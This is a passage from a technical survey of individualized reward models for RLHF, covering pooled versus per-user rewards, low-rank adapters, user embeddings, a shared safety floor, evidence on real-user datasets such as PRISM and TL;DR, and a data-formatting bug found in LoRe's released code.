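# Individualized reward functions: per-user adapters, mixtures, user embeddings and latent variables, and how to keep a shared safety floor

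## What an individualized reward function is

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score, r(x, y), that predicts how much people will like the response. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train or steer the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Usually, one reward model serves all users, so the same response to a prompt gets the same score regardless of who asked. An individualized reward function, r(x, y, u), adds the user u as a third input, so it can score a terse answer above a detailed one for one person and below it for another.

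People differ in this way about tone and length as well as politics and morals. Individualizing a reward function is difficult because each person provides very little data and some rankings should not vary between people.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The training data are comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a pick depend on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

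P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means that people pick y₁ about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded picks most probable. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap here is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model scores the chosen response 2.2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.3 if it scores it 2.2 lower.

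Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states that adding a constant to all of one user's scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, the trained policy or the top-ranked response. Comparing scores across users is also risky. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, warn that learned rewards can have very different scales for different users, which makes it harder to train a policy on all of them.

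The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the reward to change the policy. The policy learns to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The odds between two responses therefore change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by about nine, and a gap of 0 changes nothing. Developers can also leave the policy's weights alone and apply the reward when a question arrives, for instance by generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score.

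### What one reward does to disagreement

Suppose user A prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.9 and user B prefers it with probability 0.1. A's own reward gap is +2.2 and B's is −2.2. Now pool their comparisons in equal numbers and fit one reward. The penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of comparisons that y₁ won, which is 0.5, and the gap that gives 0.5 is 0. Both users had a strong preference, and the fitted reward contains none. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use the case of one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones: the two responses end up with nearly the same score, and neither user gets what they like. The pooled number is also exactly what two indifferent users would have produced, so nobody can tell from the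 score that there was a disagreement. (Distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores in place of one, can detect the conflict but cannot tell which user is on which side.)

When the groups are unequal in size, the minority fares worse. If 80% of users are like A and 20% are like B, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. That probability is off by 0.16 for A-type users and by 0.64 for B-type users. The reward also favors the response B-type users dislike, so with β = 1, training almost triples the odds of that response over the one they want. At 95% to 5%, the pooled probability reaches 0.86 and the minority's error grows to 0.76.

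Li and colleagues prove in general that, on the training data, one pooled reward reproduces the vote share for each pair of responses and always gives the smaller group the larger error, which increases as the majority grows. They call this majority voting. The name fits best when a system returns only the top-scoring response, because then 51% of the comparisons are enough to determine the output. The reward still reflects the vote share, and a policy trained with a strong drift penalty will still produce some responses the minority likes.

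### The shared part and the personal part

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes moving from r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), starting with the simplest method, which is to train a separate reward model on each user's own comparisons. In theory this would be the best method if each user supplied enough data, but they seldom do. Lee and colleagues point out that PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries talking to language models, has an average of only 5.7 conversations per person. Nearly every practical design therefore combines what it learns from all users with a little learned from each one.

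The simplest way to write this is as a sum:

r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + p(x, y, u)

Here s is the part shared by every user, and p is the personal part. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this form for agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the shared part is a penalty for unsafe actions and the personal part is each user's goals. They note that the decomposition is not unique. If every user gives correct arithmetic one extra point, that point can go in s or in each user's p, and the predicted choices are identical. Similarly, a developer may label one term "safety", but the comparisons alone do not ensure that training puts the safety judgements in that term.

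In most designs the split runs through the model's weights or its inputs, and two devices recur.

The first is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It leaves a neural network's original weight matrices frozen and adds to each one the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares giving each user their own B and W with giving each user their own W but sharing one B among all users. When B is shared, it determines the directions in which any user's reward can differ from the original model, and each user's W determines how their reward differs along those directions.

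The other device is the user embedding, a vector that represents a user and that the model receives along with the prompt. All users share the same model weights and differ only in this vector. Li and colleagues build it by adding a personal offset to a common vector, and new users get the common vector alone. They suggest that the common vector can represent what users agree on, such as factuality and safety. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the formula doesn't restrict the offsets to matters of taste. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with a short written summary of the user, which the user can read and correct.

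With these pieces in hand, five designs cover most of the work on individualized rewards.

| Design | Stored for each user | Shared by all users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model or adapter | A whole reward model, or the adapter's matrices B and W (only W if B is common) | With whole models, at most the starting point; with adapters, the frozen original weights, and B if it is common |
| Weights on shared reward dimensions | A short list of weights | The scoring functions that the weights multiply |
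| Mixture | Proportions over the experts, or the information from which a router computes them | The experts, and the router if there is one |
| Embedding or profile | A vector, or a written summary | The reward model that takes it as input |
| Latent variable | Past comparisons, or the probability distribution inferred from them | The encoder that does the inferring, and the reward model that uses the result |

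A reward dimension is one of a small set of scoring functions shared by all users. Bose and colleagues compute several such scores for a response and add them up with weights specific to the user. A mixture blends complete reward functions, called experts, each of which could represent one person's preferences by itself. A router sets the weight of each expert. The two designs are closely related, since one version of PAL, a framework that describes each user as a blend of prototype users, is a special case of the formula of Bose and colleagues.

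A latent variable is a user's unobserved type. Poddar and colleagues train an encoder, a network that takes a few of a user's choices and returns a probability distribution over types, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Lee and colleagues combine designs by inferring a distribution for each user and using it to derive the weights on shared reward dimensions.

### Pluralistic alignment and its bounds

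The argument for individualized rewards grew out of a complaint about whose preferences pooled rewards reflect. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, March 2023) described a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one well-known preference dataset, about 20 workers had supplied 80% of the data, and in another, the five busiest contractors had supplied half. Because a pooled reward counts comparisons rather than people, those who label more pairs have more influence on it. On this view, systems trained this way were already personalized to a few people whom nobody had chosen for that purpose.

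*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the wider programme its terms for three ways a system might handle disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopt a given perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give answers in the same proportions as some population does (distributional pluralism). An individualized reward is closest to steerable pluralism, with one person's perspective as the target. Sorensen and colleagues want steering to stay within an acceptable range, and they name hate speech as an attribute developers may wish to rule out.

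*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, treats personalization as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it. A system that predicts one person's choices well may not represent a population, and one that represents a population may not predict individual choices well. In the survey's example, two equal groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two figures. The model gets the overall average of 0.5 exactly right, but its prediction for each group is wrong. Kang calls the empirical case for individualized rewards mixed, because some studies report gains over a single reward while others find that the single reward does as well or better.

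Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early proposal for limits on personalization in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They arrange the rules in three tiers, and no rule in a lower tier may violate one in a higher tier. The top tier, which they describe as "a non-negotiable minimum standard of safety", is law. It forbids personalizing a model towards, for example, child abuse material or incitement to genocide. The provider's own policies come second, and the user's wishes apply within whatever room is left.

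### The safety floor

In a reward model, a minimum standard has to take the form of orderings. The safety floor is a set of cases, each made up of a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻, for which

r(x, y⁺, u) > r(x, y⁻, u) for every user u.

A cut-off such as "unsafe responses must score below −5" would not work as a definition of the safety floor. The zero point is arbitrary, so a developer could meet or break the cut-off by adding a constant to every score, which would not change how the responses rank.

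Users' rewards can differ on every pair of responses that the floor does not list. For example, if someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, one user may prefer a curt refusal and another a warm one that explains the reason. Their rewards can rank the two refusals in opposite orders, as long as both rank each refusal above a response that gives the instructions.

Even so, the personal part can break the safety floor, because its purpose is to change how responses are ranked. Suppose the shared part scores a refusal 3 points above a harmful answer, and one user's personal part favours the harmful answer by 4. The total gap is −1, so the floor has failed for that user. A pooled reward prevents this when the majority outvotes such users. In the 80–20 example, let y₁ be the safe response and B the user who wants the unsafe one. The pooled reward keeps the safe response ahead by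 1.05 for everybody, including B. An accurate individualized reward gives B a gap of −2.2, and the better it fits B, the more reliably it breaks the floor. Averaging therefore wrongs minorities on matters of style, but it also protects people when a minority wants harmful responses.

Personalizing a reward model can make it less safe even when no user wants anything harmful. Dong and colleagues tuned a reward model to individual users, then tested it more generally. On two of their three datasets, both synthetic, it became better at predicting users' choices but clearly worse at safety and reasoning, with declines of up to 20%. They call this loss the personalization tax. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on quickly adapting reward models to new users, describes a "fundamental tension between individual preferences and shared ethical boundaries" and suggests pairing the personalized reward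 with a common safety model that filters or constrains the output. Lin and Brown's penalty is another option, and it preserves the orderings if it is larger than anything the personal part of the reward can offset.

A safety floor that only orders responses requires the safe one to score higher than the unsafe one, but doesn't specify by how much. A reward that scores the safe response 0.1 higher meets the floor, but with β = 1 it raises the odds of that response by only about 11%, so a policy that tended to give the unsafe answer will still give it nearly as often.

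## Checking that there are individual preferences to learn

All five designs can give different users different rewards even if everyone wants the same thing, because the user-specific part can fit the noise in each person's choices. A developer who personalizes on such data adds training and storage and puts the safety floor at risk for no benefit. Checking first takes little effort. The dataset alone gives a rough upper limit on the gain from personalization, and training a small model shows whether any of that gain is achievable.

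### Disagreement, consistency and data per user

Dong and colleagues describe three datasets by how much their users differ. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In Reddit TL;DR, real annotators choose between two summaries of a post, and Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had judged the most. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users, and each model's scores determine that user's choices.

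| Dataset | Users | Comparisons | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Agreement of each user with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5, real | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Dong and colleagues call anyone who agrees with the majority less than half the time a minority user. PersonalLLM has such users, and the most extreme agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so a model that predicted the majority vote perfectly would do worse than a coin flip for that user. On TL;DR, every user agrees with the majority on at least 81% of pairs.

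Careless choices inflate the share of pairs with any disagreement. Eight people with identical tastes who each pick the wrong response one time in ten would still disagree on 57% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁸). Five such people would disagree on 41%, not far below TL;DR's 49%. To separate taste from noise, a developer needs to know how consistent each person is, meaning how often they make the same choice when they see the same pair again. Simulated users are built to be perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues give no consistency figure for TL;DR, but they guess that people rarely exceed 0.9, and note that consistency drops when someone has no strong view or the two responses are nearly alike.

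Measuring consistency takes a few repeat sessions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" response. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high inconsistency even among qualified evaluators who compared complex, high-quality answers.

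Dong and colleagues combine disagreement and consistency into what they call the room for personalization. It is the gap between the accuracy of one pooled reward, which a developer can have without personalizing, and the consistency of the users, since no model can reliably predict choices that people would not repeat. If the majority vote stands in for the best possible pooled reward and consistency is 0.9, TL;DR has room for only 3 to 9 points, depending on the annotator. P-SOUPS has room for 41 to 49. In PersonalLLM it runs from 7 points for the most typical user to 67 for the least typical. (The upper end is approximate. If people repeat 90% of their choices, a perfect predictor would match between 90% and 95% of them, depending on whether they waver on a few toss-ups or a little on everything.)

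The simulated datasets therefore leave far more room for personalization to help than the one with real people, and much of the field's evidence comes from simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, evaluates its personalized reward model on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users. High accuracy on such benchmarks shows that a design can use individual preferences if they exist, but not that real users' comparisons contain them.

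The remaining statistic, the number of comparisons per person, varies enormously between datasets. After the filtering in *One Adapts to Any*, TL;DR has 40 annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each, while PRISM has 1,287 users with about 6 dialogues each. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots, has few heavy users. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, ended up with 38 who had at least 25 comparisons for training. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), lies in between, with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and as many as 249 conversations from one person. Its annotators were told to rank responses purely by their own opinions and values. The instructions are worth checking in any dataset, because annotators who follow a common rubric will make similar judgments whatever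 their tastes.

With 15 held-out comparisons from a user, the measured accuracy of predictions about that user's choices has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so tests for individual preferences have to average over many users.

### Comparing a user's own reward with everyone else's

A personalized reward model should be compared with the best model that has no information about the user, rather than with chance (50%). In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark with evaluation criteria specific to each user, the best such models scored 70–75%, because a clear, constructive answer tends to suit everybody. A model given the user's actual criteria scored about 98–99%, so the benchmark does contain individual preferences, but a personalized model that scored 72% would not have shown that it had learned them.

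A better test scores each user's held-out choices with three rewards: one fitted to that user, one fitted to the whole population, and one fitted to another user picked at random. Personalization is worthwhile only if the user's own reward predicts those choices better than the population reward does. Comparing the user's own reward with the other user's isolates what is specific to the person, because both rewards reflect what people have in common.

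Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that makes these comparisons easy. A frozen reward model first turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. The individual reward is then

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

The K columns of the matrix V are directions in the embedding space, each a possible way of scoring a response. The vector w̄ holds the population's weights on those directions, and δᵤ holds user u's deviations from them. Multiplied out, this is the sum of a shared part, e · Vw̄, and a personal part, e · Vδᵤ. (Weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues that this one extends.)

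Comparisons alone cannot determine that split, so Eldagla and colleagues penalize the size of each part during training, with separate strengths. If the penalty on deviations is heavier, training puts whatever most users share into w̄. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training leaves a pooled reward, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

They applied this to 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and to 1,029 users of PRISM. On Community Alignment, the personal part changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The full model beat the frozen reward model it started from by 3 points and kept that whole gain when every δᵤ was set to zero, so the gain came from the shared part. On both datasets, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than another user's reward did.

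Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16 and found no gain from the personal part at any of them. With no penalty, it changed accuracy by −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Too strong a penalty therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of gain, even though the tuned setting was the heaviest on the grid. The personal part also didn't help the users with the most data, whether the 141 with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

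They then tested the case that matters most in deployment, a new user who has made only a few choices. They fitted V and w̄ on 140 users, froze both, and learned only δᵤ for each of 60 other users.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared reward only | With the personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
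| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

New users did slightly worse with a personal part than with the population's reward at every budget. At 5 comparisons the error bar covers zero, so the loss is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain.

A few users can gain even when the average gain is near zero. If 10 of the 200 Community Alignment users had each gained 10 points, the average would have risen by about half a point, well beyond the reported error. If only two users had gained that much, the average would have risen by 0.1 points, too little to notice.

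Averages can hide much more when the users who differ are rare. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on DSP, a benchmark with majority and minority preference styles. The pooled reward was right 71.7% of the time overall, but 78.8% for the majority and 31.5% for the minority. Li and colleagues' user-embedding method raised overall accuracy by only about 5 points, to 77.1%, but more than doubled accuracy for the minority, to 69.7%. Poddar and colleagues' latent-variable method did not help the minority, scoring 30.9%. A developer should therefore check accuracy for each user, or at least separately for those who often disagree with the majority, before concluding whether personalization helps.

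### Planting preferences to test the test

A null result can also mean that the method cannot find individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by creating data with known preferences and testing whether their method recovered them.

The first control used 60 invented users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others from a list of ten, such as confidence or fluency. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had instead judged responses written to suit them, a single shared reward could have scored well just by recognizing responses written to please a user. With the common pool, users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs, and no shared reward can be right for both sides of a disagreement.

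On one split of the data, the pooled reward predicted 52% of held-out choices correctly, and each user's own reward predicted 91%. Averaged over four random seeds, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate on their choices than another user's reward. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same difference was about 0 points.

The invented users had about 240 comparisons each, far more than most PRISM users, so the second control kept PRISM's real responses and its small number of comparisons per user. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and planted a new one, with half the users favoring the direction and half opposing it. Planting the preference raised held-out accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83. A user's own reward reached 0.88 and the pooled reward 0.57. Fifteen comparisons per user are therefore enough to find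 an individual preference of that strength.

The planted preference was strong, though. Its signal was half as large as the typical distance between the embeddings of two responses, and all of it lay along one direction. If real differences were equally large in all 4,096 dimensions, any single direction would hold about 1/64 of that distance, and the planted signal would be about 32 times larger. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Eldagla and colleagues report no weaker nonzero signal. The invented users were also easy to learn from, because they never made a careless choice and the researchers discarded pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent.

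The paper limits its null results to what this method can recover from these embeddings with this amount of data, and does not rule out preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings represent differently. All the real-data tests used a single frozen reward model. Even with the invented users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction. The null results are good evidence against large, simple differences between users in these two datasets, such as half wanting confident answers and half disliking them, but much weaker evidence against subtle differences.

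### The formatting error in LoRe's released code

To compare their method with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues ran the code LoRe's developers had released and found an error in its data preparation. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, so when it formatted each conversation for the reward model, the rejected response had square brackets and quotation marks around it and the chosen response did not.

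A model could therefore identify the winning response from the punctuation, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out pairs had the same brackets, so testing on them did not expose the problem, and held-out accuracy was about 0.98. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, it fell to about 0.59, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. They also discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns in which the rejected response was empty and the code had fed it to the model as a bare pair of brackets. They report that LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected the accuracies in the LoRe paper.

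The released code had a second fault. LoRe is supposed to stay close to the pretrained reward model's scoring direction, but the code loaded the model without its scoring layer and used a column from an unrelated internal layer as that direction. This made both the baseline and the anchor wrong.

Several routine checks would catch errors like these:

- Read the exact text that enters the model, for a few chosen and a few rejected responses.
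- Compare the accuracy with the users' consistency. If people repeat at most 90% of their choices, a model that predicts 98% of them is almost certainly using something else.
- Try to predict the choices from trivial features such as length or punctuation. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count picked the preferred response 50.8% of the time, so length was not the explanation there.
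- Hold out whole prompts or conversation turns. If the same response appears in both training and test pairs, a model can memorize which responses win.
- Run the untouched pretrained reward model on the same data, and confirm that its published scoring layer is the one in use.

Another common check is to randomly swap the winners and losers and train again, which should reduce accuracy to chance. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. However, this check would not have detected the brackets, because swapping the labels also breaks the link between brackets and losing. The comparison with another user's reward is more reliable because every user's reward could exploit the brackets equally well, so the difference between them would have stayed near zero.

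### What other studies of real users find

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit from personalization on PRISM in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained several personalized reward models and one pooled reward model on the same base model, then tested them on 139 new users. The pooled model scored 77.9%. The best personalized model was PReF, another method that gives users weights on shared reward functions, at 74.3%. PAL scored 70.7%, Poddar and colleagues' method 68.4%, and LoRe 66.0%.

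Those figures come from one comparison per user, 139 in all, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With every available comparison, the order at the top stayed the same but the gap shrank, with the pooled reward at 64.5%, PReF at 62.7% and PAL at 62.5%. A second pooled reward, which averages the reward over all the words of a response, scored 59.2%, below several personalized models. So on PRISM a well-chosen pooled reward is at least as good as the personalized ones, but its lead over them is smaller than the gap between the two pooled rewards.

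On TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues found the opposite. PAL scored 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the pooled reward, although PReF and the method from Poddar and colleagues still scored below the pooled reward. The annotators were real people, 10 of whom supplied about 2,100 training comparisons each.

Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for TL;DR with much less data, and also report a gain on Chatbot Arena. Their method first learns each user's weights from ordinary comparisons. It then predicts which responses in a large unlabeled pool each user would like or dislike, and trains again on the confident predictions. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 annotators, it predicted 70.7% of their held-out choices, against 63.2% for a pooled reward. For 20 further annotators who supplied 50 comparisons each, the figures were 70.1% and 64.3%. The method of *One Adapts to Any*, which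 works differently, also reached about 70% in both groups, so the result does not depend on one design. Most of the gain remains without the unlabeled responses, since a version that didn't use them scored 69.5% and 69.7%.

On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' method scored 83.0% for 19 users with 25 comparisons each and 81.0% for 19 others with 12 each. The pooled reward scored 80.3% and 78.1% for the same groups. Gains of nearly 3 points are promising, but the test set had only 571 comparisons and results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. Most of the other personalized methods did no better than the pooled reward.

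The TL;DR gain is larger and two research groups found it, so it deserves as much weight as the nulls on PRISM and Community Alignment. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from individual preferences. Both groups compared personalized models with a separately trained pooled reward, and a personalized model may have learned the shared preferences better. The pooled rewards had room to improve, since they matched TL;DR annotators only 63–74% of the time, while the majority vote in Dong and colleagues' data matches them 81–87% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with 100 comparisons per annotator, the pooled reward was even slightly less accurate for those annotators (63.2%) than the pretrained model it was built on (64.5%). Removing the personal part from a trained model, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would answer the question, but their experiments did not include TL;DR.

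If the TL;DR gain is individual, the most likely reason is that each annotator repeats the same task, so a habit such as favoring more detailed summaries can show up in every comparison. Conversations in PRISM and Community Alignment cover many subjects, and a person's preferences on one may not help much in predicting their preferences on another. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment users with more than 200 comparisons showed no gain, while TL;DR annotators with 100 did.

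Comparing accuracies across papers is not a reliable way to settle such questions, because even the pooled reward, which uses no information about the user, gets very different scores on what is nominally the same dataset. The table adds the baselines from *P-GenRM* (2026), which proposes a personalized reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores.

| Dataset | Study | Accuracy without personalization |
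|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Rezk and colleagues, one comparison per user | 77.9% |
| PRISM | Rezk and colleagues, all comparisons | 64.5% |
| PRISM | Eldagla and colleagues, shared part only | 63.3% |
| PRISM | *P-GenRM* | 63.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Rezk and colleagues | 73.7% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | 63.2–65.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 78.1–80.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | *P-GenRM* | 67.2% |

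Scores for personalized methods vary even more. PAL scored 87.0% on TL;DR in Rezk and colleagues' experiments but about 57% in Xu and colleagues', where it scored below the pooled reward. The two groups used different base models and annotators, and very different amounts of data. Studies also differ in which users they drop, how they turn conversations into pairs, and whether they average over comparisons or people.

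Sometimes even the labels differ between papers. Rezk and colleagues point out that the "PRISM" results in the original PReF paper come from simulated choices. PReF needs many users to judge the same pair, which PRISM's participants did not do, so PReF's developers had GPT-4o-mini choose on behalf of each user. This produced 90,450 comparisons, with simulated choices from exactly 50 users for each pair. Rezk and colleagues' version has about 27,000 real comparisons. A model's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the accuracy of a pooled reward that the same researchers trained and tested on the same comparisons.

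## Training a separate model or adapter for each user

A reward model trained only on one person's data isn't diluted by other users' preferences, but it can't learn from their data either. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, so storing one for each of a million users would take 14 petabytes. Developers therefore usually keep one frozen model and store only an adapter for each user. Even the "individual reward models" that Dong and colleagues tested are rank-16 adapters on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

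### Private adapters and adapters with a common factor

Let Θ be one of the frozen weight matrices, with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. User i's version of it is one of these:

Θᵢ = Θ + BᵢWᵢ (private adapter)

Θᵢ = Θ + BWᵢ (adapter with a common B)

B has d₁ rows and k columns, W has k rows and d₂ columns, and k is the rank. (Most papers call the second factor A and write a private adapter as BA, but W follows Liu and colleagues.) For an input vector h, user i's adapter adds BWᵢh to the layer's output. Wᵢ reduces h to k numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. If all users share B, every user's change is a combination of the same k directions.

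The table gives the storage for 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, at rank 8 and two bytes per number.

| What each user has | Numbers per matrix | Storage per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own full matrices | 16.8 million | 2.1 GB | 2,100 TB |
| Private adapter | 65,536 | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Own W, common B | 32,768 | 4.2 MB | 4.2 TB |

Most of the saving comes from the low rank. Sharing B only halves the remaining storage, because each user still needs a separate W. Storing 8.4 TB is cheap, but the developer also has to train a million adapters, retrain them as people's preferences change, and load the right one for each request.

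### What sharing a factor gains

The better reason to share B is that every user's comparisons then help to fit it. Liu and colleagues put an upper bound on the comparisons each user must supply before the policies trained on the learned rewards fall short of their targets by at most ε on average. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is d₁d₂/ε if each user has full matrices, and

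(d₁k/N + d₂k) / ε

if N users share B. By the same measure of complexity, private adapters need k(d₁ + d₂)/ε. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the numerators are 16.8 million for full matrices, 65,536 for private adapters, and 39,322 for five users with a common B. These numbers show how the need for data scales. They don't estimate how many comparisons a person has to make.

Adding users shrinks only the first term. With a million users, the numerator is still about 32,768, half the private figure, because each user's own comparisons must determine Wᵢ. Sharing B therefore reduces the shortage of data but does not eliminate it.

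Sharing B also introduces an error that more data can't fix. If k directions could express every user's ideal weight change, there would be no such error. Whatever those directions miss stays in the bound as a bias, and the bound for a single user has an extra term for how far that user's ideal change lies from the shared directions. Someone with unusual preferences can therefore get worse results than the average guarantee suggests.

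Liu and colleagues took the five busiest annotators in Reddit TL;DR, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and added rank-32 adapters to two language models. On Llama-3 8B, the best version with a common B predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, against 73.25% for the best competing method. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of a little over half a percentage point, so the GPT-J difference could be chance.

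Both winning versions first trained one adapter on everybody's comparisons, then gave each user a separate W. The first stage took up a tenth of the training on Llama and two thirds on GPT-J. Sharing B worked better than sharing the other factor for all five annotators and both models, although earlier work on adapters had recommended the opposite.

### Individual adapters against other designs

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR. The most informative comparison is between a pooled reward, individual adapters, and Li and colleagues' user-embedding method.

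| Dataset | Training comparisons | Pooled reward | Individual adapters | One model with user embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| TL;DR | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| TL;DR | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Individual adapters are a strong baseline on the two simulated datasets. With the most data, they beat the pooled reward by 12 points on PersonalLLM and 31 on P-SOUPS. Learning across users added another 2 to 6 points.

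However, learning across users is not always better when data are scarce. With 1,000 comparisons on P-SOUPS, the individual adapters were 19 points ahead of the shared model, but with 10,000 the shared model led 83% to 79%. P-SOUPS users have opposite preferences, so a shared model probably needs many examples to tell them apart, whereas each individual adapter is trained on only one user's preferences.

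On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with preferences from real people, individual adapters did slightly worse than the pooled reward at both sizes in the table. They also never reached the 65% scored by an off-the-shelf reward model that had not been trained on these annotators' data.

The largest PersonalLLM training set had 100,000 comparisons per user, more than any real person would make. Even 1,000 comparisons is about 45 times the average for the PRISM users whose data Rezk and colleagues used to train their models.

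Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each PersonalLLM user, including number 8, the minority user who agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs:

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 83% | 82% | 82% | 78% | 86% | 73% | 58% | 35% |
| Individual adapters | 87% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 89% | 89% | 73% | 71% |
| One model with user embeddings | 90% | 83% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 95% | 88% | 57% |

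A private adapter raised the minority user's accuracy from 35% to 71%. The shared model with embeddings reached only 57% for this user, although it had the highest average accuracy of the three methods. Users 2 and 3 lost 2 and 5 points when they moved from the pooled reward to private adapters, because they agree with other people often enough to benefit from their data.

User 8 can also be served without a private adapter. Group Preference Optimization, which processes a user's past comparisons with a small extra network, reached 81% for that user but scored below 50% for users 2 and 7.

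### When a user has only tens of comparisons

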